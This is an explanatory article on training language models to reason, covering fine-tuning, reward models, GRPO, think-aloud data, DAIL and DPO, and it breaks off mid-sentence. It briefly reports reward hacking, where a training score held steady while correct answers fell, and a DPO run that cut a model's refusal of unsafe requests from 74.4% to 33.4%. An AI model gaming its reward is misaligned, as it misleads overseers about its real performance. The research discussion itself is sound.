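# Training AI on human reasoning with preference pairs, process reward models and rubrics

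## What a reasoning trace is and how models are trained on it

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it to answer questions and work through problems, a phase called post-training. They now devote much of post-training to reasoning, which involves training the model to write out the steps of a calculation or argument and to get both the steps and the conclusion right.

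People can help train models to reason by writing down or saying aloud how they solve a problem, or by correcting or grading a model's solution. A grade can be a choice between two solutions, a mark on every step, or a score against a written list of criteria. Each kind of grade calls for a different training method.

### Traces, and an example

A reasoning trace is the series of written or spoken steps by which a person or a model gets from a problem to an answer. Each step is usually a line or a sentence that someone can judge separately. A model's reasoning trace is usually called a "chain of thought". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes its original form as a prompt containing the words "Let's think step-by-step". Developers now train models to reason in steps. A typical training prompt, from *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee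 Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another, with no explanation in the answer.

The model generates the text between the reasoning markers in the same way as any other text. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so earlier steps can help with later ones. A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Traces are not guaranteed to be faithful, even when every line is correct.

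The running example from here on is an invented problem, simple on purpose. Of 64 tiles, 16 are blue; at the same ratio, how many of 200 tiles are blue? Suppose a model writes three traces:

| Trace | First step | Second step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The blue share is 16/64 | Divide both numbers by 16 to get 1/4 | 50 |
| B | The blue share is 16/64 | "Cancel the 6s" to get 1/4 | 50 |
| C | The blue share is 16/64 | 16/64 is 1/3 | about 67 |

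Trace B strikes out a digit because it appears both above and below the fraction line. This is not a legitimate operation, and it works here by luck. According to MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation*, it works on exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators, including 16/64. If 12 of 24 tiles were blue, cancelling the 2s would also give 1/4, although the true share is a half, and the answer for 200 tiles would be 50 instead of 100. The second step of trace B is a trace error, meaning an incorrect step in a trace whose final answer is right.

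### Copying

A model fresh from its first round of training only continues text. Asked for the capital of France, it may reply with the next question in a quiz, to take Lambert's example. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. A developer collects prompts paired with good responses and adjusts the model so that each token of each response becomes more probable, given the tokens before it. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, training lowers the loss

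L = − Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}), with the sum running from t = 1 to T.

The sum usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, so that the model learns to write responses rather than questions. The formula doesn't mark any token as right or wrong, so training on trace B makes cancelling the 6s more probable, just as training on trace A makes dividing both numbers by 16 more probable.

SFT takes little compute and trains stably, because every token provides some signal. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training small models, reports a run in which the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 in 313 updates while token accuracy rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. Token accuracy measures how often the model predicts the demonstrator's next token, not whether it solves the problem. Verma's team also fine-tuned a model on thousands of expert traces in which someone searched, found the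 results thin, searched again with a better query and only then answered. On a real question, the model ran one search, got mediocre results and answered anyway. It had learned to imitate the procedure but not to judge when to repeat it. This is an anecdote about one small model, but there is some reason to expect the problem, since the loss rewards only resemblance to the demonstrations.

### Comparing

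It is often easier to say which of two responses is better than to write a good one. In learning from comparisons, an annotator looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. A developer can then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. The standard recipe, which Lambert derives from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, turns two such numbers into a probability:

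P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability. If the reward model gives trace A a score of 2 and trace C a score of 0, the predicted probability that A wins is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it gave both the same score, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss about 0.69, so training would push the scores apart. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. The scores can therefore rank A above C, but they don't establish that A is correct. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of pairs to train the language model directly, without a separate reward model.

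### Rewarding

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a problem, something scores the attempt, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The model needs no example response to copy. The language model is called the policy in this setting, meaning a probability distribution over the traces it might write for a given problem. Verma contrasts SFT, which maximises the likelihood of demonstrated tokens, with RL, which maximises the expected reward of the model's own tokens.

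In practice developers rarely maximise reward alone. The usual objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a trace that the policy writes for problem x and r is the reward. The second policy, π_ref, is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training. KL divergence is a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price of moving away from the reference. The penalty is there because the starting model already has many abilities worth keeping, and because a policy with no such restraint can wander off into strange text that happens to score well.

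The reward itself can come from a reward model fitted to comparisons. It can also come from a judge model, a language model that decides whether a response or trace meets a criterion. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, describe a variety that first writes a critique of a step and then scores the step in the light of it. The third source is an ordinary program, for instance one that compares the final number with the known answer or runs a piece of code against its tests. The result is a verifiable reward. In the notation of *F-GRPO* (2026), the i-th attempt at a problem receives

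R_i = R_w + (R_c − R_w) · 1[attempt i is correct],

where the last factor is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. R_c is typically 1, and R_w is 0 or −1.

With R_w at 0, traces A and B each earn 1 and trace C earns 0. The checker correctly rejects the wrong answer, but it cannot distinguish A from B.

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several traces for one problem and compares each reward with the group's average. For the three traces the average is 2/3, so traces A and B are 1/3 above it and trace C is 2/3 below. (The full algorithm rescales these differences, which does not change their signs.) The update then pushes up the probability of every token in A and B and pushes down the probability of every token in C. "Cancel the 6s" gets the same upward push as "divide both numbers by 16". The first step, 16/64, is correct and identical in all three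 traces, so it gets two pushes up and one push down of twice the size, which cancel out if we ignore corrections for length. If the model had written only A and B, both rewards would have equaled the average, and the model would have learned nothing about this problem from the update.

A single score for a whole trace does not show which steps caused a good or bad result. Working that out is called credit assignment. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a trade-off between two kinds of reward. Outcome rewards are reliable when the checker is trustworthy, but they are sparse and carry no direct information about which steps were useful. Step rewards are denser, but they come from learned models, which can be biased and which a policy can exploit. Replacing the checking program with a learned model does not solve credit assignment by itself. An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained on traces labelled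 only by whether the final answer was right, and Lambert notes that this training does not capture errors of reasoning.

Outcome rewards must weed out some bad methods over many problems, because those methods often give wrong answers. Digit cancelling, for example, would fail on nearly every other fraction. But many right answers still come from wrong reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tests a 4-billion-parameter model, trained by RL on outcome rewards, on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A problem counts as solved if any of N attempts succeeds. The score rises with N when only the final answer has to be correct, but it is significantly lower and seems to flatten as N approaches 64 when the reasoning has to be correct too. This result comes from one small model on one exam, so the size of the gap may not carry over to larger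 systems.

RL also has trouble getting started when every attempt fails. Verma's search model at first produced only malformed queries, which all failed the format check, so RL had no successful attempts to reinforce. A short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed traces fixed this without any change to the reward. This is one reason developers tend to use SFT before RL. RL adds little ability that the model didn't already have, at least at this scale. In Verma's measurements, it raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by about three.

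A different failure is reward hacking, in which training raises the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, so the run would have looked healthy to anyone watching only the score. Trace B counts as reward hacking if the developer wanted sound arithmetic, because a policy can earn the reward by learning to cancel digits instead, but not if the developer only wanted correct answers about tiles.

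### Human traces and human judgements

"Human data" can mean either a human trace, which is reasoning that a person wrote or spoke, or a person's judgement of reasoning that a model wrote. Discussions of training on human reasoning often confuse the two. A human trace contains the person's own steps, in words the model might never have produced, while a judgement may contain only a verdict on what the model wrote.

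InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the template for the field, used both kinds of material at separate stages. According to Lambert, OpenAI first ran SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. It then fitted a reward model to comparisons between model responses on 33,000 prompts, and finally ran RL on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the responses. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests rather than reasoning problems, but the two kinds of material have the same roles in training on reasoning.

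PRM800K, the best-known collection of human step labels, records people's judgements of a model's reasoning. Zheng and colleagues describe labellers checking each step of a chain of reasoning. A system trained on PRM800K therefore learns what people accept in a model's mathematics, rather than how people do mathematics themselves.

The word "expert" can also mislead, because an "expert trace" may come from a model rather than a person. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses "expert traces" from o3-mini, an OpenAI model. DeepSeek likewise began training its reasoning model R1 on more than 100,000 reasoning samples. By Lambert's account, it took these from an earlier model of its own and filtered them heavily.

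Human traces are mostly used for SFT, and human judgements for comparisons and rewards. Some data combines the two. When a teacher repairs the second line of trace B, the resulting text is partly the model's and partly human, and the repair also implies a judgement that the original line was wrong.

Judgements could also distinguish trace A from trace B. A preference pair with A chosen and B rejected would indicate that A is better, but not where B goes wrong. A step label of "incorrect" on the second line of B would locate the error without marking down the correct first line. A rubric, a list of written criteria for scoring the whole trace, could give the reason B is worse by including the criterion "reduces the fraction by a valid operation".

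Each of these needs a reader who notices the error, and people sometimes miss it. *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (Ekhad, 2017) recounts a story from the game theorist Haim Shapira, who once reduced 64/16 to 4 in front of his students by crossing out the 6s. A minute passed before one of them objected.

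## What records of human reasoning contain, and what happens when a model copies them

Developers can train a model on three main kinds of human reasoning records: solutions written for a reader, transcripts of what someone said while working, and notes on what someone was thinking while using a chatbot. These records differ mostly in what they leave out.

A written solution to the tile problem might be a single line: "16/64 = 1/4, so 50." The writer already knew the answer, cut everything that hadn't helped and left the division to the reader. A think-aloud transcript, which records what a person says while solving a problem, would be messier: "Sixteen out of sixty-four, is that a fifth? No. Sixteen, thirty-two, forty-eight, sixty-four, so it's a quarter. Half of two hundred is a hundred, so fifty." It includes the false start and the check, but the speaker halves 100 without mentioning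 it. A chatbot user's note might read: "I only want a rough number for the order, and this reply is far too long." The note contains no arithmetic, but it records what the person wanted, which the solution and the transcript leave out.

### Can people report their own thinking?

In psychology, the best-known case for verbal reports is Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon's *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). It argues that people can say what currently occupies their attention, so thoughts voiced as they arise are usable evidence of the steps a person is taking. Talking may slow the work without changing those steps. Explaining the steps, however, adds work that the task didn't require, and an explanation given afterwards also depends on memory. People can report little about well-practised steps, because those steps need little attention.

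Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe what caused their own judgements, and offer a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, shoppers choosing between identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson asked shoppers to explain their choices afterwards, whereas Ericsson and Simon wanted people to talk during the task without explaining anything. "Sixteen, thirty-two, forty-eight" is therefore better evidence of how someone got to a quarter than "I used my knowledge of fractions." A polished solution is written to show that the answer is right, and its author may have found the answer some other way, so it is not really a report in either sense.

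Thinking aloud may also change how people think. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. The study asked 640 people to think aloud over ten problems each, and had another 60 play without that instruction. Those asked to think aloud solved 49% of problems, against 53% for the others on the same problems, and took about seven seconds longer on average. The difference in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), and with so few people in the comparison group I would not rule out a real drop of a few points. But the same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that thinking aloud didn't change how people approached them. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence of a change in behaviour.

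### Transcripts in bulk

Think-aloud research stayed small for decades because someone had to read and code every transcript. Wurgaft and colleagues automated this work, using a speech-to-text model to transcribe the recordings and a language model to turn each transcript into a graph. The graph's nodes are the sets of numbers still available, and its edges are the operations the player considered. Human coders took over eight hours to code 50 attempts, and at that pace would have needed 816 hours for the whole collection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded the collection in under two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

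The transcripts are cheap to collect but need a lot of cleaning. Of 6,400 attempts, 4,947 were usable. Most of the rest contained nothing relevant to the task, even though the software told quiet participants to speak up every 20 seconds. Base pay was $6.35 per participant, or about 80 cents per usable transcript before bonuses and platform fees. The transcripts show ordinary people searching, with little visible planning. Participants named a subgoal, such as trying to make two factors of 24, in only 9% of attempts. They also tried more operations when they failed than when they succeeded, so a developer who keeps only the successful transcripts discards much of the search.

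*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* pairs a larger collection of transcripts, 44,038 in all, with the choices people made in risky decisions. Language models that read the transcripts predicted those choices better than classic cognitive models or neural networks did. This is good evidence that what people said is related to what they chose, but weaker evidence that it describes how they reached the decision. Someone who says "I'll take the safe one" reveals the choice without explaining how they made it.

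In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) look more closely at the process behind people's choices. They had a language model write small programs to predict the choices of 72 people between gambles, either from each person's choices alone or from the choices plus transcripts of the person thinking aloud. Adding the transcripts improved the fit to held-out choices on average, but only for 60% of participants. For 69%, it also changed the type of the best program, for instance from comparing the two options directly to first working out an overall value for each. Choices alone can leave the process ambiguous, just as an answer of 50 doesn't show whether someone followed trace A or trace B of the tile problem. But Xie and colleagues don't report how often the type would change between two runs on the choices alone, so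 some of the changes may be noise.

### Wrong human traces and wrong model traces

The largest comparison of human and model reasoning on the same problems is by Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They collected 1,346 think-aloud traces from online participants on 30 problems that need no special expertise. Ten were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy (a friend is slow to answer texts, for example), and ten were open-ended case analyses. They also had fifteen language models solve each problem once, which produced 450 traces. They then had another model, GPT-4.1, score each trace for 28 "cognitive elements", such as logical coherence, verification and self-awareness, as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2), and adjusted the scores for length.

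The averages Li and colleagues report imply that only about 500 of the 1,346 human traces, or 38%, ended in a correct answer. The wrong human traces were also less coherent, averaging 1.02 for logical coherence compared with 1.81 for the correct ones. In model traces the difference was only 0.18, so wrong traces were nearly as coherent as correct ones.

Participants who were going wrong often seemed to know it, and some said they were not good at this type of problem. Meta-cognitive controls, which monitor and steer one's own reasoning, took up 25% of a wrong human trace and 17% of a correct one. The self-awareness score was only slightly higher in wrong traces (0.88, compared with 0.82 in correct ones), so much of the difference in share comes from wrong traces containing less of the other kinds of reasoning. Wrong model traces, by contrast, contained less checking than correct ones. The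 share given to verifying individual steps was 71% lower, and the share given to assessing overall progress was 44% lower.

The meaning of "wrong" is somewhat unclear here. For problems without a definite answer, Li and colleagues describe a judge model that compares each response with one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. If they graded the human traces in the same way, a participant who gave sensible but unusual advice about the friend may have counted as a failure. This grading could also inflate the gap in coherence, as a judge may mark rambling speech down for both correctness and coherence. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) is at least consistent with that gap. It compares learners' spoken steps in a tutoring program with a model's imitations of them, and its subtitle describes the models as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

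Fine-tuning on raw transcripts like these therefore means training mostly on failures, and the model would copy the muddled reasoning too. Filtering by final answer helps with the story problems, but it keeps traces that reached the right answer by luck and is not much use when there is no agreed answer. Copied expressions of doubt can also be inaccurate. "I'm not good at this type of problem" may be true of the person who said it, but a model that copies it has learned when people tend to say it, which may not match when the model is likely to fail.

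The difference also affects how to clean the data. Filtering out incoherent traces should remove many bad human traces but few bad model traces, because those read well.

### What chatbot users were thinking

*ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected a different kind of thought, the kind people have while using a chatbot. The study recruited 1,058 people online, and each did two everyday tasks of their choice with a chatbot, with ten minutes for each task. Participants could attach private notes to the conversation, giving either their reason for sending a message or their reaction to a reply. The chatbot, one of 20 models, never saw the notes. The figures used here, 2,155 conversations and 10,174 notes, come from the May 2026 version of the paper. The abstract on the ICML conference site gives 2,206 and 10,556.

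People left a lot out of their messages. In one conversation, a user asked what to prepare for a conference trip to Brazil and received a standard checklist. The user wrote in a private note that it was generic and cluttered and ignored the conference, but the next message only asked for a checklist broken down by stage of the trip. Across the collection, a judge model scored how fully users' messages expressed their thoughts, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). Reasons averaged 3.22 and reactions only 2.00. Frontier models had limited success guessing the thoughts from the conversation, averaging 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions on a similar scale.

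Jin and colleagues then used the reactions for training. They picked out the replies that had disappointed someone and prompted a model to rewrite each one in the light of the user's note. The rewrite and the original became a preference pair, with the rewrite as the chosen response, and they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they made rewrites guided only by the user's next message, both from the same conversations and from WildChat, an older collection of chatbot logs. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of instruction following, gave these win rates after an adjustment for style:

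| Training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.5% |
| WildChat, rewrites guided by messages | 41.5% |
| ThoughtTrace, rewrites guided by messages | 43.6% |
| ThoughtTrace, rewrites guided by thoughts | 48.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on rewrites of any kind. Private thoughts add 4.5 points over messages from the same conversations, and some of that gain may come from quantity, since the notes yielded about 1,000 disappointing replies and the messages only 450. I don't think this counts much against the method, because people complain more when asked what they think than when chatting, and finding more complaints is useful. But because the quantities differ, the experiment can't show whether a single private note is worth more than a single follow-up message.

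Jin and colleagues acknowledge that asking for notes may also have changed the conversations. Someone who expects to record a reaction may form a sharper one. The notes also describe what people wanted from a reply, so they would help a model learn that a customer needs only a rough number of tiles, but not how to calculate it.

### Why copying an expert can make a model worse

Experts' written solutions are the obvious source of human reasoning on difficult mathematics. Fine-tuning on human solutions can work, and Uesato and colleagues used it as a starting point for school-level word problems in 2022. But it can harm a model that has already learned to reason at length.

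Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, attribute this to the solutions being off-distribution, meaning that the model would be very unlikely to write them. Experts write for readers who can fill gaps, so they skip steps with phrases like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain". A model that relies on its written steps then has to jump to the result. Expert solutions also omit the search for an answer, including the dead ends and corrections that a reasoning model has learned to use.

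The SFT loss makes this worse. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training is therefore influenced most by the places where the expert writes least like the model. Some of those places contain the insight that makes the solution valuable, but many are gaps or matters of style, and the loss weights tokens only by their probability. The same problem can occur when a human trace is the chosen half of a preference pair.

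Expert traces are also expensive. Mendes and colleagues estimate that a high-quality solution to a very hard problem costs more than $1,000, over a thousand times the base pay spent per usable Game of 24 transcript. A developer who has bought only a few hundred of them needs to get a lot from each.

### Expanding the solution first

Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL) has the model write most of the trace itself, using the expert's solution as a guide. It gives different information to two frozen copies of the starting model.

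The first copy, called the teacher, sees the problem and the expert solution, while the model being trained, the student, sees only the problem. For an ordinary instruction-following model, the teacher can write out a full solution, with a prompt that tells it to work as if solving the problem for the first time and to skip no steps. Reasoning models do this badly. They keep mentioning the reference solution, and they correct themselves less than usual because they have already seen the solution.

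So for reasoning models the student and teacher write together. At each position:

1. The student proposes the next token.
2. The teacher checks how probable that token is, given the expert solution and the text so far.
3. If the probability is at least a threshold τ, which the experiments set at 0.8, the token stays.
4. If not, the teacher supplies a token of its own.

Suppose the expert's solution to the tile problem is "16/64 = 1/4, so 50". The student might start as usual with "The blue share is 16/64". If it then proposes "Cancel" and the teacher gives that word a probability of 0.1, the teacher replaces it with its own choice, perhaps "Divide". The finished trace follows the expert's reasoning in wording close to the student's own. For the instruction-following model, the expanded solutions were on average about four times as long as the originals.

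Expansion creates a new problem. A teacher that knows the answer may bluff, and write a line that arrives at the right number without deriving it. Ordinary SFT would train the student to bluff too. The second frozen copy is there to prevent this. It sees the problem and a bare list of results from the solution, in our example 1/4 and 50, with the reasoning stripped out. With so little to go on, it tends to jump from one result to the next. Training then minimises

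L = Σ [ KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ · KL(student ‖ shortcut copy) ],

with the sum running over the tokens of the expanded trace. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's predictions and the second pushes it away from the shortcut copy's. The weight γ is 0.1, so the pull is much stronger than the push.

Suppose the next word can only be "divide" or "clearly". The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, while the shortcut copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Without the second term, the loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher's 0.7 for "divide", and adding the term raises that to about 0.75. The shift is small, but it is repeated at every token where the two copies disagree.

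### What DAIL gained

Mendes and colleagues built two training sets. One has 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), each of which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, with solutions from a community website. The other has 669 olympiad proof problems with solutions by Evan Chen, a coach of the US olympiad team. Both sets of solutions already existed, so the experiments did not involve paying anyone $1,000 a problem to write them.

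The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on the 417 problems. Each cell shows the percentage of test problems solved on a single attempt, then the percentage solved at least once in 128 attempts. GRPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm from the first section, used here with a reward for correct final answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 and 2025 | BeyondAIME | IMO-AnswerBench |
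|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8 / 51.7 | 4.1 / 41.0 | 6.8 / 33.5 |
| GRPO on the same 417 problems | 9.0 / 53.3 | 4.2 / 40.0 | 7.7 / 32.8 |
| GRPO on over 40,000 other problems | 12.0 / 41.7 | 4.9 / 27.0 | 7.7 / 27.8 |
| DAIL on the 417 problems | 8.8 / 63.3 | 4.3 / 46.0 | 6.4 / 37.8 |

DAIL clearly helps if you can make 128 attempts at a problem and have some way to spot the right one. It does little for the first attempt, which is the one most users see, and the first-attempt score fell slightly on two of the three benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the large set improved first attempts, but the model solved far fewer problems in 128 tries. The benchmarks are also small, and the gain on BeyondAIME amounts to five of its 100 problems.

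Plain SFT on the human solutions made the model do worse on the benchmarks than it did without training, even though it did very well on the 417 problems it had trained on. This is what you would expect if the model had memorized the solutions without learning how to work them out. However, the comparison used Qwen2.5, which is not a long-form reasoning model. Mendes and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that SFT damages long-form reasoning models.

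Part of the gain seems to come from expanding the traces alone. On BeyondAIME, a model trained towards the teacher without the push away from shortcuts solved 44% of problems within 128 attempts, compared with 46% for the full method and 41% for the untrained model. A difference of two problems out of 100 is weak evidence that this push helps, although the full method also beat ordinary SFT on the expanded traces across the pooled benchmarks.

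The proof problems have no final answer for a program to check, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot use them. After training on the proofs, two Qwen3 reasoning models solved about as many benchmark problems in 128 attempts as the original models did with twice the token limit. The limits ranged from 512 to 4,096 tokens, which is low for models whose reasoning traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

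DAIL also needs a student that is already fairly good. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, solved 24% of BeyondAIME in 128 attempts both before and after training. Where the model can already find some right answers, reinforcement learning may work better if only the first attempt counts. On a simple maze task, DAIL raised first-attempt accuracy from 13.5% to 20.6%, while GRPO reached 43.5%.

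### Recording reasoning for alignment

Some people have wanted records of human reasoning more to make AI safer than to make it more capable. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $200,000 for a first set of text-adventure stories whose writers recorded the thoughts behind each passage, and another $1 million for ten times as many. MIRI hoped that a model trained on such records would produce thoughts that people could read.

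Models now write out their reasoning, but they learned to do so mainly through reinforcement learning and traces from other models, not from MIRI's stories. I also doubt that the stories would have settled whether a model's visible thoughts were its real ones. An author who composes thoughts for a paying reader is more like someone writing up a solution than someone thinking aloud, and a model can learn to write convincing thoughts just as it learns to write convincing stories.

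Some people have also called for recording how alignment researchers work, so that models could learn to help with the research. The proofs in DAIL are mildly encouraging, since they suggest that a few hundred expert examples can help even when no program can check the answer. But Chen's proofs are known to be right, whereas people still disagree about which approaches work in alignment research. A record of someone competently pursuing a bad idea could look a lot like a record of someone pursuing a good one.

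Mendes and colleagues more modestly suggest using their method to teach models to reason in a human-like way about refusals and privacy policies, though they haven't tested this. It would at least be easier to find people who agree on what a good example looks like.

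## Learning from preference pairs of traces with DPO

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model only traces to copy. A preference pair also gives it a trace to avoid, such as trace B of the tile problem, which was rejected in favor of trace A.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to the InstructGPT recipe. That recipe trains several models and samples new text throughout reinforcement learning, whereas DPO needs one round of training on a fixed set of pairs.

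### From a choice to a loss

The derivation starts from two formulas in the first section. One is the Bradley-Terry model, written here with y_w for the chosen trace and y_l for the rejected one:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The other is the reinforcement learning objective with its KL penalty:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If you knew the reward r, you could write down the policy that maximises this objective:

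π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all traces, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting the formula into the objective confirms it, because the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

Suppose the reference model can write only our three traces, with probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. Let their rewards be 2, 1 and 0, and let β be 1. Multiplying each probability by exp(r) gives 1.48, 1.36 and 0.30, so Z is 3.14. Dividing by Z gives the best policy, which writes A with probability 0.47, B with 0.43 and C with 0.10. B is almost as likely as A, despite its lower reward, because the reference model gave B a higher probability.

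A real model can write far too many traces for anyone to compute Z(x). The way round this is to solve the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term depends on the problem but not on the trace. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same problem, so the term cancels. In the example, the log-ratios for A and B are 0.86 and −0.14, which differ by 1, as the rewards do.

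The final step is to put the policy being trained, π, in the place of the unknown π*, and to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)].

The margin m measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen trace and away from the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

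The derivation shows that a policy matching people's choices between all traces is also the best policy for the reward behind those choices, provided that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. But a real dataset has only a handful of pairs per problem, and the loss doesn't determine what happens to traces outside those pairs. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, so their good results are weak evidence that it works for reasoning.

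### What an update does to each trace

For one pair, training moves the model's parameters in the direction

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

The first gradient makes the chosen trace more likely, as SFT would, and the second makes the rejected trace less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the update the same way, into positive and negative learning.

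The factor σ(−m) scales the pair's gradient. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so m is 0, the factor is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. By the time m reaches 3, the factor is below 0.05 and the pair has little further effect. If the policy has moved the wrong way and m is −2, the factor is 0.88. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

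In the pair with A chosen and B rejected, both traces open with "The blue share is 16/64", so the two gradients for that line are identical and cancel. The update raises the probability of "Divide both numbers by 16" and lowers that of "Cancel the 6s", as intended. But it also lowers the probability of everything that follows in trace B, including the 1/4 and the 50, which are correct. The update directly lowers the probability of those numbers only where they follow the cancelling, but it may also affect them in other contexts because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

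If trace B had opened with "Blue tiles make up 16/64", the update would have lowered the probability of that line too, even though it is correct. Pairs of whole traces therefore leave much of the credit assignment problem unsolved.

### When the chosen trace becomes less likely

Suppose β is 0.1, a common setting, and training raises the log-probability of trace A by 2 and lowers that of trace B by 5. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 5) = 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40. If training instead lowers A's log-probability by 3 and B's by 10, the margin is 0.1 × (−3 + 10) = 0.7, so the loss is the same. But trace A becomes about seven times as likely in the first case and about one-twentieth as likely in the second.

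Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the second case likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls and so does the average log-probability of the chosen responses. This is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both chosen and rejected responses became much less likely after DPO, on test data as well as training data. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work in which DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. Part of the asymmetry arises because a log-probability can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit. When β is 0.1, a chosen trace that starts at −20 can add at most 2 to the margin, while the amount a rejected trace can add by falling is unlimited.

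The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. Razin and colleagues call the shift benign if probability moves from trace A to a rewording of it, and catastrophic if it moves to something much worse. They produced catastrophic cases in small models even with a single training prompt, using one word as the chosen answer and another as the rejected one. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

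A language model has a vector for each word, and it scores the word by the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO update moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. When the two words mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common. Suppose the vector for "No" is (2, 1), for "Never" (2, −1) and for "Yes" (−2, 3). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0, 2). A small step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2 units, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 6. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, but "Yes" gains most. If the three words began with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, "No" becomes less likely even though its score rises.

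For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. You add up the model's internal states over each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. When they trained models on batches of 512 pairs, the batches with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. Pal and colleagues had earlier attributed these falls to pairs whose texts differ by only a few edits, but the number of edits did not predict the falls in these tests.

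Pairs of similar responses can undermine safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often by training it with DPO on pairs of its own responses. The model already refused most of the time, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. After training, its refusal rate had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

### Adding an SFT term

An obvious remedy is to reward the model for keeping the chosen trace likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

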